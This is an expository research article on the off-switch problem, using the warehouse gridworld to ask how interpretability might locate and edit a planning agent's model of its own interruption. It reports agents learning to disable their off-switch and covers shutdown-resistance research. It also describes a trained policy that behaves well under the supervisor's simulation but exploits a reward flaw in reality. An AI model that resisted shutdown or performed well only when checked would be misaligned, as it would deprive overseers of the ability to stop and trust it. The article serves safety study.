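# Locating and editing a planning agent's internal model of its own off-switch

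## The off-switch problem, planning agents and tools for reading networks

The off-switch problem is how to build an artificial agent that does not work against people's attempts to stop it. An agent here is a program that observes its surroundings, takes actions and earns a numerical reward for the results. People may need to stop one for maintenance, or because it is about to hurt someone. An interruption occurs when an outside party stops an agent or replaces its actions. The off-switch is the mechanism that causes the interruption, including its trigger and anything that can disable it. An agent usually earns less reward once someone has stopped it. If its actions can affect the switch, the plan that earns the most reward may therefore include disabling it, even though nobody designed the agent to preserve itself.

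The worry dates back to at least 1951, when Alan Turing spoke in a radio address of "turning off the power at strategic moments". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes him and models the problem as a robot's choice among three options. The robot can carry out an action at once, which is worth U to a human. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0, or it can propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the switch. Suppose the robot is certain of U and treats the human's decision as random, with probability p of allowing the action. Waiting is then worth pU, which is never more than the larger of U and 0, so the robot gains nothing by letting the human decide. The paper proposes a robot that is unsure what the human values and treats a press of the switch as evidence about it.

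Researchers disagree about how far such arguments apply to agents produced by real training. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) re-examines the formal argument that trained agents will avoid shutdown. *ShutdownMod* (2026), a shutdown evaluation, cites a paper by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish on shutdown resistance in some of the most capable language models.

Interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally, suggests another remedy. If an agent plans to avoid an off-switch, part of its network presumably carries information about how interruption works. A researcher who found that part might be able to edit it.

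### The warehouse example

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) turns the off-switch problem into a task small enough to work out by hand. An agent has to cross a warehouse, represented as a small grid of cells. It starts at the top of the right-hand column and has to reach a goal in the bottom left corner. The route passes through a narrow corridor that contains an interruption tile. The tile has a 0.5 probability of holding the agent in place until the end of the episode, meaning one complete attempt at the task. A button at the bottom of the right-hand column, away from the corridor, disables the tile. The agent loses 1 point per step, even while it is stuck, and earns 50 for reaching the goal, which ends the episode. No episode lasts longer than 100 steps.

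This task illustrates the basic terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents on reward. The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, here mainly the agent's position and whether the tile is still active. An *action* is one of the four moves left, right, up and down. The *reward* is the number the agent receives after each action. A *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state, possibly at random with fixed probabilities. The *value* of a state is the expected total future reward from that state, which depends on the policy the agent follows from there.

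Take a direct route of 7 steps and a detour past the button of 13 steps; both lengths are illustrative. An agent that takes the direct route and gets through earns 50 − 7 = 43. If the tile stops it, it ends the episode with −100. Since both outcomes are equally likely, the expected reward is

0.5 × 43 + 0.5 × (−100) = −28.5.

The detour always earns 50 − 13 = 37. So the starting state has a value of −28.5 under the policy "go straight" and 37 under "press the button first", and an agent that maximises reward disables its off-switch. This also holds at much lower interruption rates. With an interruption probability of q, the direct route is worth 43 − 143q, which drops below 37 once q passes about 4.2%. The actual grid in DeepMind's released code, *ai safety gridworlds*, has routes of 8 and 12 steps, which earn 42 and 38 without an interruption. The same calculation gives −29 for the direct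 route and 38 for the detour.

A *world model* is the part of an agent that predicts what follows from a state and an action. Besides walls and ordinary movement, an accurate world model of the warehouse would have to capture that stepping on the interruption tile leaves the agent stuck half the time, and that stepping on the button removes that danger. In the code, the interruption overrides the agent's move with "up", which runs it into a wall, and the button deletes the tile from the grid.

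The designers want an agent that ignores the button. Leike, Krakovna and Orseau (2017) explain in *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments* that the agent should always pass the tile and risk the interruption. Technically, they want *indifference*, meaning that the agent should gain nothing by causing or preventing an interruption. To measure this, they gave the task a second score, which the agent never observes and which counts reward only in episodes where no interruption is due. Taking the detour to press the button lowers this score by 4 points.

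### What two trained agents did

Leike and colleagues trained two standard agents of the time, A2C and Rainbow, on the task. Each had a small network with two hidden layers of 100 units. They trained each agent for a million steps from 20 different random starting points and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. A2C learned to press the button, while Rainbow took the direct route and showed no sensitivity to the interruption.

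The difference comes from how the two algorithms learn. A2C, an on-policy method, shifts its policy towards actions that led to more reward in its own recent experience. Half of its trips through the corridor ended at −100 and none of its trips past the button did, so training pushed it towards the button.

Rainbow is an off-policy method. For each state and action, it estimates the reward the agent would receive if it took that action and then acted as well as possible. When the tile overrides "left" with "up", the training program has to record the bad result under one of the two actions. The researchers changed their implementation to record it under "up", the move the agent actually made. The estimate for "left" then draws only on the times the agent did move left, when the interruption tile behaves like any other corridor tile. Leike and colleagues stress that the result depends on this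 detail. The result also agrees with what Orseau and Armstrong proved about off-policy learning in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016).

So Rainbow's indifference came from bookkeeping during training, and a different line of code could have removed it. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) also shows behaviour towards the switch varying with the training conditions, in a toy simulation where a "child" network can disable a "mother" who interrupts its reward. In the conditions labelled STOP, the child frequently switched her off in all five training runs, while in the "correction" conditions the probability that it did so rounded to zero.

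A2C and Rainbow do not plan, however. They learn which actions tend to earn reward, without a world model that predicts consequences step by step. An agent that consults such a model before acting can do something like the calculation above itself, so how its training program recorded an overridden move may matter less.

### Learned planners

A *learned planner* is a trained agent that chooses actions by predicting and comparing their consequences. Some learned planners do this with an outer search program that calls the network again and again. The usual form is Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out sequences of future actions and averages the values it finds along them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, describes two well-known systems of this type. AlphaZero, which plays Go, chess and shogi, has a network with two outputs: a value for the current position,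 and a *policy prior*, a first guess at how good each move is, which tells the search where to look first. The rules of the game supply the next position exactly. MuZero keeps the search and drops the rules, so it has to learn a world model, which it does with three functions:

$$s^0 = h(o_{1:t}), \qquad (r^k, s^k) = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad (p^k, v^k) = f(s^k).$$

The function h turns the observations so far into an internal state. The function g takes an internal state and a simulated action and predicts the reward and the next internal state. The function f takes any internal state and produces a policy prior p and a value v. In the warehouse, a search using these functions would simulate the walk into the corridor and get a low average, simulate the walk past the button and get a high one, and pick the button. It could do this even if the policy prior had favoured the corridor, because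 the search can override the prior.

Other networks appear to plan internally, with no search program around them. The best-known case is the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine. According to *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026), Jenner and colleagues found in 2024 that this network encodes the best move several turns ahead, and that its output depends on that information in certain positions. An engineer can log every branch that an outer search visits, but the only record of planning inside the network is in its *activations*, the numbers it computes internally for a given input.

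### Probing, activation patching and steering

Three methods for working with activations recur throughout this subject. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys all three and their weaknesses.

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read a chosen fact from a network's activations. In the warehouse a researcher would record the activations h at some layer in many states, label each state by whether the interruption tile is active, and fit a simple function such as

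$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

to predict the label. If the probe does well on states it has not seen, the information is there. Whether the network ever uses it is another matter, since activations can carry leftovers that no later layer reads. In the warehouse this is a real danger: pressing the button changes the picture that the agent receives, so a probe could succeed just by picking up a trace of the input. A powerful probe may also work out the answer for itself. One check is to train the same probe on random labels and subtract that accuracy from the real one. Barez and colleagues call the difference the probe's selectivity and recommend treating probes as a source of hypotheses for causal tests.

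*Activation patching* is such a test. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies some activations from one run into the other, and looks at whether the output changes. If S is the set of components that receive the copied activations $\tilde{h}_S$, and M is a number that summarises the output, the effect on input x is

$$s_S(x) = M(f(x)) - M(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde{h}_S]})).$$

For the warehouse, x could be a state with the tile active, the copied activations could come from the same state with the tile removed, and M could measure how strongly the policy prefers moving toward the button over moving into the corridor. A large drop in that preference would mean that the patched components carry information the detour depends on. A small effect is harder to interpret, because networks often hold the same information in several places and the unpatched copies may sustain the behaviour.

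*Steering* means adding to or overwriting activations while the network runs in order to change its behaviour. In the common version the researcher averages the activations over two sets of inputs, takes the difference v, and adds a multiple of it at some layer:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v.$$

Here α sets the strength. In the warehouse, v could be the average activation with the tile disabled minus the average with the tile active. The network might then compute as if there were no interruption to avoid. Barez and colleagues warn that steering is brittle. A direction that works on one set of inputs may fail on another, and steering with it can disturb several things at once. If steering changes the agent's behaviour, that shows the direction has a causal influence but doesn't explain the mechanism.

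Being able to read a fact from a network's activations does not guarantee that editing those activations will change its behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports an example in a setting similar to the warehouse, where the language model GPT-OSS-20B moved through a grid. Probes could decode task-relevant facts from its activations. The researchers then patched in activations, at a single layer, from versions of the grid in which the agent or the goal stood somewhere else. The model's chosen action never changed in 456 runs, but patching all layers at once always changed it. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the information is spread across layers, so a narrow edit leaves enough of it intact. GPT-OSS-20B was not trained with tree search, but an attempt to edit an off-switch representation could easily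 run into the same problem.

### The open question

Could these methods find the part of a learned planner that models how it gets interrupted, and change that part so that the agent stops planning around interruption? In the warehouse, the edit would succeed if an agent that used to press the button now walked straight through the corridor, while still finding the goal and avoiding the walls. An edit that stopped the button presses only by making the agent worse at planning would not count.

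Searches of preprints in late 2026 found no study that had located an off-switch representation in an agent trained with search. There is little interpretability work on agents of any kind. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), which looks at agents built on language models, describes earlier work as limited to toy environments or static settings. The available evidence is about related representations, such as future moves in chess, planned box pushes in the puzzle game Sokoban, and goals in mazes. Its relevance to off-switches depends on how closely a network's model of its own interruption resembles those representations.

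## What would count as an internal representation of an off-switch

An agent that avoids the interruption tile in the warehouse may contain a model of how the interruption works, or only a marker for where the tile is or an expectation of low reward when the tile is near. An edit that removed one of these could leave the others in place. The table lists five candidates for an internal representation of the off-switch, from weakest to strongest, each with a change to the warehouse that distinguishes it from the weaker ones.

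| | Candidate | What the network contains | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Location marker | A feature for where the tile or button is | Build a new layout |
| 2 | Low value | Lower expected reward near the tile | Add a harmless tile |
| 3 | Loss-of-control prediction | A prediction that moves will stop working | Replace the tile with equally costly lava; compare with the goal |
| 4 | Mechanism model | What triggers the interruption and what disables it | Disconnect the button |
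| 5 | Self-model | That the system being stopped is the one doing the planning | Stop a second robot instead |

### Telling the five apart

A *location marker* is the easiest to find, because the agent's input image already shows the tile and the button. The researcher only has to rule out a pattern tied to one cell of the training grid, and can do so by testing the agent on a new layout, where a location marker should follow the tile to its new position. However, a location marker describes only the current state. *General agents contain world models* (2025) distinguishes such representations from predictive world models, which an agent can use to plan.

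*Low value* is a drop in the network's predicted reward when the agent is near the tile. To separate it from location, the researcher can train the agent on a grid that also has a second tile, of another colour, that does nothing. The network may well represent both positions, but its value estimate should fall only near the tile that interrupts the agent.

Some researchers would already call this a model of the environment. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, argue that a network must develop an implicit world model to estimate value well. They look for that model by slightly altering the observed state and recording how the value estimate changes. In the warehouse, deleting the tile from the picture should raise the value estimate at the start from 37 to 43.

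However, different mechanisms can produce the same values in an agent trained without an explicit world model, as *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) points out. Suppose the tile were a patch of glue that holds the agent for 71 or 72 steps, with equal probability, and then releases it. The direct route would return 50 − 78 = −28 or 50 − 79 = −29, an average of −28.5, which is also its value with the interruption tile. An agent that only has to reach the goal could store the same number for both tiles. The paper hypothesizes that training on a rich enough set of goals removes the ambiguity. For example, if the agent sometimes had to be past the corridor by step 90, it would need to tell the two tiles apart, since the glue always releases it in time and the interruption tile holds it half the time.

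A *loss-of-control prediction* is a prediction that the agent's moves will stop having any effect. A researcher can distinguish it from a prediction of low value by replacing the interruption tile with lava. An agent interrupted on the direct route loses 143 points, so the lava burns the agent half the time, deducts the same number of points and then lets it walk on. The direct route is still worth −28.5 and, if the button also drains the lava, the detour is still worth 37. The best behaviour is the same in both warehouses, but the action "left" still moves the agent left after a burn and does nothing after an interruption. If a probe trained on the interruption tile also responds to the lava, it probably detects bad outcomes in general.

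The goal provides the reverse check, because reaching it earns 50 points and also ends the agent's moves. A pattern that responds to the tile and the goal but not to the lava is tracking the end of control, regardless of reward. If the pattern didn't respond to the goal, that would prove little, because a network could represent being stuck and being finished separately. It may do so in the warehouse, where the episode continues while the agent is stuck. For the same reason, even a perfect continuation flag (a world model's prediction of whether the episode continues after the present step) would miss the interruption.

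A *mechanism model* also covers what triggers the interruption and what disables it. To test for one, the researcher disconnects the button, so that pressing it leaves the tile active. The detour now costs six extra steps and buys nothing:

0.5 × 37 + 0.5 × (−100) = −31.5,

compared with −28.5 for the direct route. Once an agent with a mechanism model has evidence that the button is dead, it should stop going there, and its estimate for the detour should fall from 37 to −31.5. An agent that has merely learned that heading for the button pays off will keep doing so until enough bad episodes have worn the habit away.

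Psychologists run much the same test on people. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a version in which participants learn two sequences of three stimuli, each leading to its own reward. They then see only the later part of each sequence, with either the rewards or the third stimuli swapped, before choosing between the two starting points, which they have not revisited. The two kinds of swap can give different results. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* examines an algorithm that stores, for each state, how much time the agent can expect to spend in every other state. The algorithm can adapt when rewards change, because it can combine its stored predictions with the new rewards, but it fails when the transitions between states change, because those predictions are then out of date. An agent of this sort could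 predict a long stay on the interruption tile and still walk to a button that no longer works.

Unlike a person, a network with fixed weights doesn't learn during such a test, so its observations would have to show that the button no longer works. The researcher could first train the agent on other devices with cut wires, such as doors, then draw a wire from the button to the interruption tile and cut it in some episodes. A separate test is needed to check whether the agent models the trigger. In another gridworld by Leike and colleagues, a tile punishes the agent only when a supervisor is present, and the agent can see whether the supervisor is there. If the interruption tile worked the same way, the direct route would be worth 43 whenever the supervisor was away, and an agent that modelled the trigger would then skip the button.

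A *self-model*, in the narrow sense used here, represents the system being stopped as the same system that is doing the planning. Suppose the corridor contains a second robot, run by another program, and the tile stops that robot instead. A mechanism model can cover both cases with the rule that a robot on the tile gets stuck. The agent's own plans fail only when its own robot is on the tile, so a pattern representing that failure should appear only then.

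Even this might identify only the robot whose moves the network chooses. The original warehouse can't test for more than that, because nothing in it stops the planner. While the tile holds the robot, the program still runs the network at every step and overrides the move it chooses. In a harder version, one planner would control two robots by radio. If one robot were stopped, the planner could still finish the job with the other, but shutting down the planner would idle both. A network that distinguished those two events in its planning would have the strongest item in the table.

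### When a pattern of activations represents something

Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* proposes three criteria for representation, drawn from the philosophy of cognitive science, and turns each into an experiment on a neural network. A pattern in the network has to carry information about a property, the network has to use that information for its task, and it must be possible for the pattern to be wrong. A pattern could pass one of these tests and still only correlate with the property, without representing it.

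The measure of information is the reduction in uncertainty about the property Z that comes from knowing the activations h:

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h),$$

where H is entropy, the average uncertainty. If the tile is active in half of the recorded states, H(Z) is one bit, and a probe that never errs shows that the activations carry the whole bit. For Harding, a successful probe is enough to meet this criterion.

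This standard is easy to meet. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, points out that by this standard a person's heart rate represents their excitement, and green leaves represent past sunlight. The standard also doesn't settle what the pattern represents. In the ordinary warehouse, "the tile is active", "nobody has pressed the button" and "the corridor is dangerous" are true in exactly the same states, so a probe for one is also a probe for all three. Harding suggests testing on inputs where such properties don't occur together. The disconnected button provides some of these, because the tile is still active after the agent has pressed it.

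Another safeguard is to train the same probe on the raw observation and compare the results. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reports this comparison for an agent that plays Sokoban. Probes on the agent's activations predicted its future moves far better than probes on the picture of the board, which doesn't show those moves. The comparison would be useless for the state of the interruption tile, because a probe on the raw picture would already score perfectly.

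To test for use, Harding proposes erasing the information from the activations without changing anything else in them, then checking whether the output gets worse in the expected way. If a researcher erased the tile's state, the warehouse agent should become undecided between the corridor and the button. If it began walking into walls, the erasure probably damaged something else. Erasing only one property is difficult because the same activations can carry information about several. If no intervention can separate two properties, Harding allows that there may be no fact about which one the network represents.

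Knowing how an agent uses an internal pattern also doesn't settle what the pattern represents. Baker and colleagues discuss studies in which frogs responded to cardboard cutouts shaped and moving like worms just as they did to real worms. Researchers have known for decades that a region of the frog's brain responds to moving dark spots and drives the capture of prey, but they still debate what its activity represents. Similarly, a pattern that causes an agent to move towards the button could represent interruption, danger, or just the button as the next target.

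A more ambitious approach is *causal abstraction*. The researcher writes down an algorithm, such as "if the tile is active and the button works, go to the button", and looks for a mapping from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. The mapping holds if changing the activations has the same effect as changing the corresponding variables. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) suggests that activations can get their content from their role in such an algorithm.

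Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the mapping between them can be arbitrarily complex. In their experiments, untrained, randomly initialised language models perfectly matched an algorithm for a simple grammatical task. A researcher with a flexible enough mapping could likewise find an off-switch model in an untrained network. Allowing only linear mappings avoids this problem, but Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

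Geiger and colleagues think a good explanation predicts what the system will do in situations that weren't used to find the mapping. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, also wants representations to explain more than one narrow task, just as having a map of Toronto should help with any trip across the city. This standard suits an off-switch because an edit that works on only one floor plan is of little use. A researcher could fit the mapping on some layouts and check it on others, including some with cut wires.

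The third criterion is that the pattern can be wrong. *What does it mean to represent?* (2022) gives the example of a piece of rope that triggers someone's mental representation of a snake. The warehouse equivalent could be a dummy tile that looks like the interruption tile but does nothing. The direct route then earns 43, and an agent that presses the button anyway earns 37. Harding's test would be to change the activations so that probes classify the tile as harmless, again leaving everything else alone. If the agent now walks straight through and gains the 6 points, the original pattern misrepresented the dummy.

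Not everyone accepts this requirement. Yetman argues that accuracy alone explains neither success nor failure. A driver who stays on the highways can do well with a map that is wrong about every other street, and someone who holds an accurate map the wrong way round will reliably get lost. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) treats the criterion as redundant for its purpose of identifying beliefs. The requirement is also in tension with the information criterion. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that for the philosopher Fred Dretske a state can carry only true information, so misrepresentation would be impossible if representing were only carrying information in his sense. One can also always explain away an apparent error by widening the content, so that the pattern correctly represents "an interruption tile or something that looks like one". Baker and colleagues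 discuss the same move for brain activity that responds both to faces and to objects that resemble them, and they block it with an assumption about what the activity is for.

The criterion that a representation must be able to be false seems worth keeping for editing. Making an agent treat an active tile as harmless means deliberately making one of its representations false.

### An avoidance reflex

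An agent without a mechanism model can still act in the warehouse as if it had one. A2C, which has no machinery for predicting consequences, learned to press the button. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* describes habits similarly. The agent stores the long-run value of an action in a given context and acts on it, without consulting its current needs or its knowledge of how the environment works. After enough training on a task, animals keep performing it even when researchers have devalued the reward or removed the link between the response and the reward.

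A new layout exposes the simplest reflexes, such as "from the top of the right-hand column, go down". A reflex like "if the picture contains an interruption tile, walk to the button" would still work there. Detecting it requires a layout where pressing the button is a mistake, such as a warehouse with a second corridor that has no interruption tiles and reaches the goal in 9 steps. That route is worth 41, while the detour to the button is worth 37.

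Yetman treats success in new situations as strong evidence against memorisation, but not as proof of representation. He compares memorised behaviour to a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12. A network that goes beyond its table must be doing something else. One of Yetman's examples is a model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. It made legal moves 99.98% of the time, even with a quarter of the possible games missing from its training data. Bush and colleagues were similarly cautious about their Sokoban agent. It behaved as if it planned, and agents of its type do better with extra computing time, but complex learned heuristics could have produced the same behaviour. They therefore looked for plans in the agent's activations and tested whether changing them changed its moves.

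Theory helps only a little here. *General agents contain world models* proves that if an agent is competent enough at goals that take several steps, one can recover a world model from its policy. For agents that pursue only one-step goals, the proof gives a trivial bound, and the paper leaves open whether they need a world model. A model that one can recover from behaviour also need not correspond to any simple pattern in the activations. Geiger and colleagues make this point about a family of similar results, which do not constrain how an agent represents the structure they prove it has.

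The difference matters for editing the agent. One change to a mechanism model could alter what the agent does across many layouts. An agent with only a reflex has just a tendency to walk to the button and perhaps a low value for the corridor. A researcher could suppress the tendency, but there is little reason to expect the change to carry over to a different switch, and further training could bring the habit back, since interruption would still reduce the agent's reward. This problem might be missed if a researcher relies on a probe, which can succeed on a network with only a reflex because the network can still encode where the tile is.

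A single learned planner can also contain both a reflex and a model. Its policy prior might favour the button as a learned reflex, while its world model correctly predicts that the button does not work.

### What a board-game network could contain

Chess and Go have losses and endings, but no outside party who stops a player. A chess network can have location markers for the pieces that threaten its king, and it can assign low value to lost positions. It could also predict that its moves are about to run out, since checkmate ends the game. The chess equivalent of the lava is a hopeless position with forty moves left, which is bad but doesn't end the game. The equivalent of the goal is delivering checkmate, which ends the game with a win. A pattern that responds to both giving and receiving checkmate, but not to the hopeless position, would be a prediction that the game is about to stop.

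A chess network could also have something close to a mechanism model of checkmate, representing which enemy move delivers it and which capture or block prevents it. Capturing the attacking piece plays the same role as the warehouse button. This model would have the same structure as a model of an off-switch, so methods that can find and change one might work on the other. The difference is that the threat in chess is an ordinary legal move that a player is supposed to prevent.

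Playing a board game gives a network no information from which to learn a self-model that includes being switched off. If someone unplugs the computer mid-game, the position on the board doesn't change. Neither the rules nor the positions the network receives as input include any event that stops the program from choosing moves.

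## When training gives an agent reason to model its interruption

A chess network cannot learn about being switched off, because nothing in its training depends on whether it is switched off. The argument that other agents must contain a model of their off-switch assumes that their training includes interruptions. Interruptions reduce reward, and training adapts an agent to whatever reduces its reward. An agent that does well at a wide range of tasks must also be able to predict the results of its actions. A capable agent should therefore be able to predict its own interruption. Each step of this argument holds only under certain conditions, and several of these conditions depend on how the training program records an interruption.

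The agent first has to experience interruptions during training. *Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017) describes an agent that moved around a small grid, earning 10 points for every step in a work cell and losing 1 point for every step elsewhere. A simulated person also walked around the grid and could interrupt the agent by pressing a red button, which the agent could disable. When nobody pressed the button during training, the agent learned to go straight to the work cell and earned 9,967 points per trial. When the presses began after training, its score fell to 5,655, but it did not disable the button.

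Even an agent that experiences interruptions may learn only an avoidance reflex. Riedl and Harrison point out that an agent exploring at random might lock a door or disable the operator. The trial would then last longer and the agent would earn more reward, so it would learn to repeat the action.

### Chosen and executed actions

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study agents whose executed actions can differ from the ones they chose. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning task. It consists of states, actions, a transition function P_S(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function R(s, a) and a discount factor γ, which makes later rewards count for less. Their *Modified-Action Markov Decision Process* adds one more function:

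$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s),$$

the probability that the agent executes action a in state s when its policy is π. Without outside interference this is just π(a | s), the probability that the policy chooses a. A supervisor who overrides some of the agent's moves makes the two differ. Since P_A can depend on the whole policy, it can also describe a supervisor who inspects the hidden activations of the agent's network and lets it proceed only if satisfied.

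Whether an agent adapts to P_A depends on the objective that its training algorithm pursues. Q-learning, the method that Rainbow builds on, gives each action a in each state s a value Q(s, a). It looks for values that satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P_S(s,a)}\left[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right].$$

The right-hand side adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of the best next action, averaged over the states that a can lead to. It does not include P_A. The action a is the one the agent executed, whoever chose it, and the maximum covers every possible next action as if the agent were free to take any of them. The solution is therefore the best policy for the same task without a supervisor, however often the supervisor steps in. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning with a table of values converges to this solution if the agent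 keeps executing every action in every state. A supervisor who always overrode "left" would violate that condition.

Evolution strategies, by contrast, maximise reward directly. They try many variations of a policy and favour the ones with the highest total reward. Every override affects that total, so the search favours policies that do well under supervision, including any that avoid it.

Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning, learns the value of the policy that the agent is currently following. It replaces the maximum in the equation with the value of one next action, which the algorithm can pick in two ways. The *virtual policy value* objective draws that action from the policy π, and its solution again ignores the supervisor. The *empirical policy value* objective draws it from P_A, so it uses the action that the agent executes. An agent trained this way accounts for overrides in later steps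 but not for an override of its present choice. It will avoid states where a supervisor intervenes, for example by disabling an off-switch in advance. In some tasks, no policy satisfies this objective.

These results correct Leike and colleagues' explanation for their two agents, which relied on the difference between on-policy and off-policy learning. The virtual version of Sarsa is on-policy, yet it converges to the same policy as Q-learning.

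Langlois and Everitt tested the four algorithms on a task with an imperfect supervisor. The agent asks to do a job either in simulation or in reality, and 10% of the time it gets the opposite of what it asked for. Completing the job properly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Before any real job, the supervisor simulates the agent's policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real job and the agent gets −3. For each algorithm, all 100 training runs ended in the same policy. The average rewards in the table follow from the rules of the task, and the last column gives the results on an adapted version of the warehouse.

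| Algorithm | Asks for | In simulation | In reality | Average reward | Disables the off-switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 | No |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 | No |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 | Yes |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 | Yes |

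The evolution strategy found the policy that earns the most, which behaves well in the supervisor's simulation but exploits the reward's flaw outside it. Q-learning kept attempting something the supervisor always blocked. The paper argues that Q-learning's behaviour may be preferable because it makes the flaw obvious to the supervisor. The result also matters for interpretability, because if the supervisor checked activations, direct reward maximisation could favour a network that only looks acceptable on inspection.

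Ignoring overrides has a drawback, which appears in another gridworld by Leike and colleagues. There the agent can drink whisky on its way to the goal, which replaces most of its moves with random ones. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa, which left the off-switch alone, drank the whisky, while the two algorithms that disabled the off-switch avoided it. The four objectives also don't cover every training method. REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, behaved differently from all of them in a further test, and the paper leaves its analysis to future work. A2C is also a policy-gradient algorithm.

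### Safe interruptibility

The idea of treating an interruption as a change to the agent's actions goes back to *Safely Interruptible Agents*, in which Orseau and Armstrong describe the policy of an interruptible agent as a mixture:

$$\mathrm{INT}_\theta(\pi)(a \mid s) = \theta_t I(s)\,\pi^{\mathrm{INT}}(a \mid s) + \big(1 - \theta_t I(s)\big)\,\pi(a \mid s).$$

Here I(s), between 0 and 1, specifies where interruptions should happen, and π^INT is the policy that takes over, for example one that stops all movement. The factor θ_t rises towards 1 during training, slowly enough for the agent to keep exploring. An agent is *safely interruptible* if it learns to act as well as possible on the assumption that nobody will interrupt it again. The mixture is one particular P_A in Langlois and Everitt's terms.

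Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and ordinary Sarsa isn't. In their counterexample, an agent can stay in a safe state for a reward of 0.9 per step or take a route through a second state for a reward of 1 per step, but an interruption in the second state forces an action with no reward. With γ = 0.5, staying is worth 1.8, while the route is worth 2 without interruptions and at most 1.75 if they happen at least half the time. Sarsa therefore learns to avoid the second state, while Q-learning still prefers the route.

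They also proved a version of the result for an idealised planner, which is closer to the agents of interest here. This planner goes through a list of all computable deterministic environments, picks the first one that fits its history and follows the best plan for it, occasionally exploring at random. Interruptions appear in the history as the agent's own actions, so they don't count as evidence about the environment.

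### When the interruption is part of the environment

In the warehouse as Leike and colleagues describe it, the tile forces the agent to stay where it is. This interruption is part of the transition function P_S, under which moving left from the tile leads to the next cell half the time and to a permanent halt otherwise. Because P_S appears in the Bellman optimality equation, the guarantee of indifference no longer applies, and Q-learning would learn to press the button.

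Rainbow's indifference depended on the released code, which implements the interruption as an override. Langlois and Everitt also had to alter the grid, because their framework requires an interruption to depend only on the current state. They added a cell below the tile. The first override moves the agent into that cell, and further overrides keep it there.

The two kinds of interruption can look the same to the agent. Langlois and Everitt note that Q-learning could handle both correctly if designers treated the off-switch as an override and the whisky as a transition. But designers may not always have that choice. If an operator cuts the power to a robot's motors, the training program can record an override only if "do nothing" is one of the robot's possible actions.

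### What a learned world model would pick up

None of these experiments used a learned world model, so what follows is inference from the equations. During training, a model like MuZero's can receive either the action the agent executed or the one it chose.

If the program records executed actions, then in the data from the interruption tile, "left" always leads to the next cell and "up" always runs into a wall. These are ordinary facts about the grid, so the model has nothing to learn about interruption. A search that uses the model would value the direct route at 43 and the detour at 37. The agent would ignore the button, and there might be no off-switch representation to find.

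If the program instead records chosen actions, the same "left" works half the time and otherwise leads to a state in which no move has any effect. An accurate model has to capture the halt, its probability and the fact that the button prevents it, which is most of what the mechanism model in the earlier table requires. The recording method that gives the network a reason to model its interruption also gives the agent a reason to avoid it.

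A planner's value estimates can reflect interruptions even when its predicted transitions do not. A search usually stops before the end of the episode and relies on the network's estimate of what the remaining steps are worth. If training fits that estimate to the rewards that followed in real episodes, interruptions will lower it throughout the corridor. Leike and colleagues avoided a similar effect in Rainbow by switching off its multi-step returns, which add up several real rewards before relying on an estimate and so make the learning partly on-policy. With three-step returns, the agent quickly learned to avoid the whisky. A learned planner could likewise combine a world model that contains no interruptions with a value function that assigns the corridor a low value, in which case editing the predicted transitions would not help.

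### Ended and cut-off episodes

Many interruptions stop the episode altogether instead of leaving the agent stuck in it. The training program then has to assign a value to whatever would have come next. A common form of the target for the value estimate V(s) is

$$y = r + \gamma\,(1-d)\,V(s'),$$

where r is the reward for the latest step and s′ is the state it led to. Setting d = 1 means that the episode has *ended*, so there is nothing left to earn. Setting d = 0 at the last step means that the episode was merely *cut off*. The target then includes V(s′), an estimate of what the agent would have gone on to earn.

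Imagine that the warehouse tile stops the episode on the spot, and that the agent reaches it on the fourth of its seven steps. An agent that gets through has three steps left, worth 50 − 3 = 47. If the program treats interrupted episodes as ended, they are worth −4 in total, and without discounting the direct route is worth

0.5 × 43 + 0.5 × (−4) = 19.5.

The detour past the button is better, at 37 points. If the program instead treats interrupted episodes as cut off, it credits the agent with the missing 47 points. The direct route is then worth −4 + 47 = 43 whether or not the interruption happens, so the agent has no reason to press the button. A world model that learns to predict a continuation flag from the same labels would learn to expect the interruption in the first case but not in the second.

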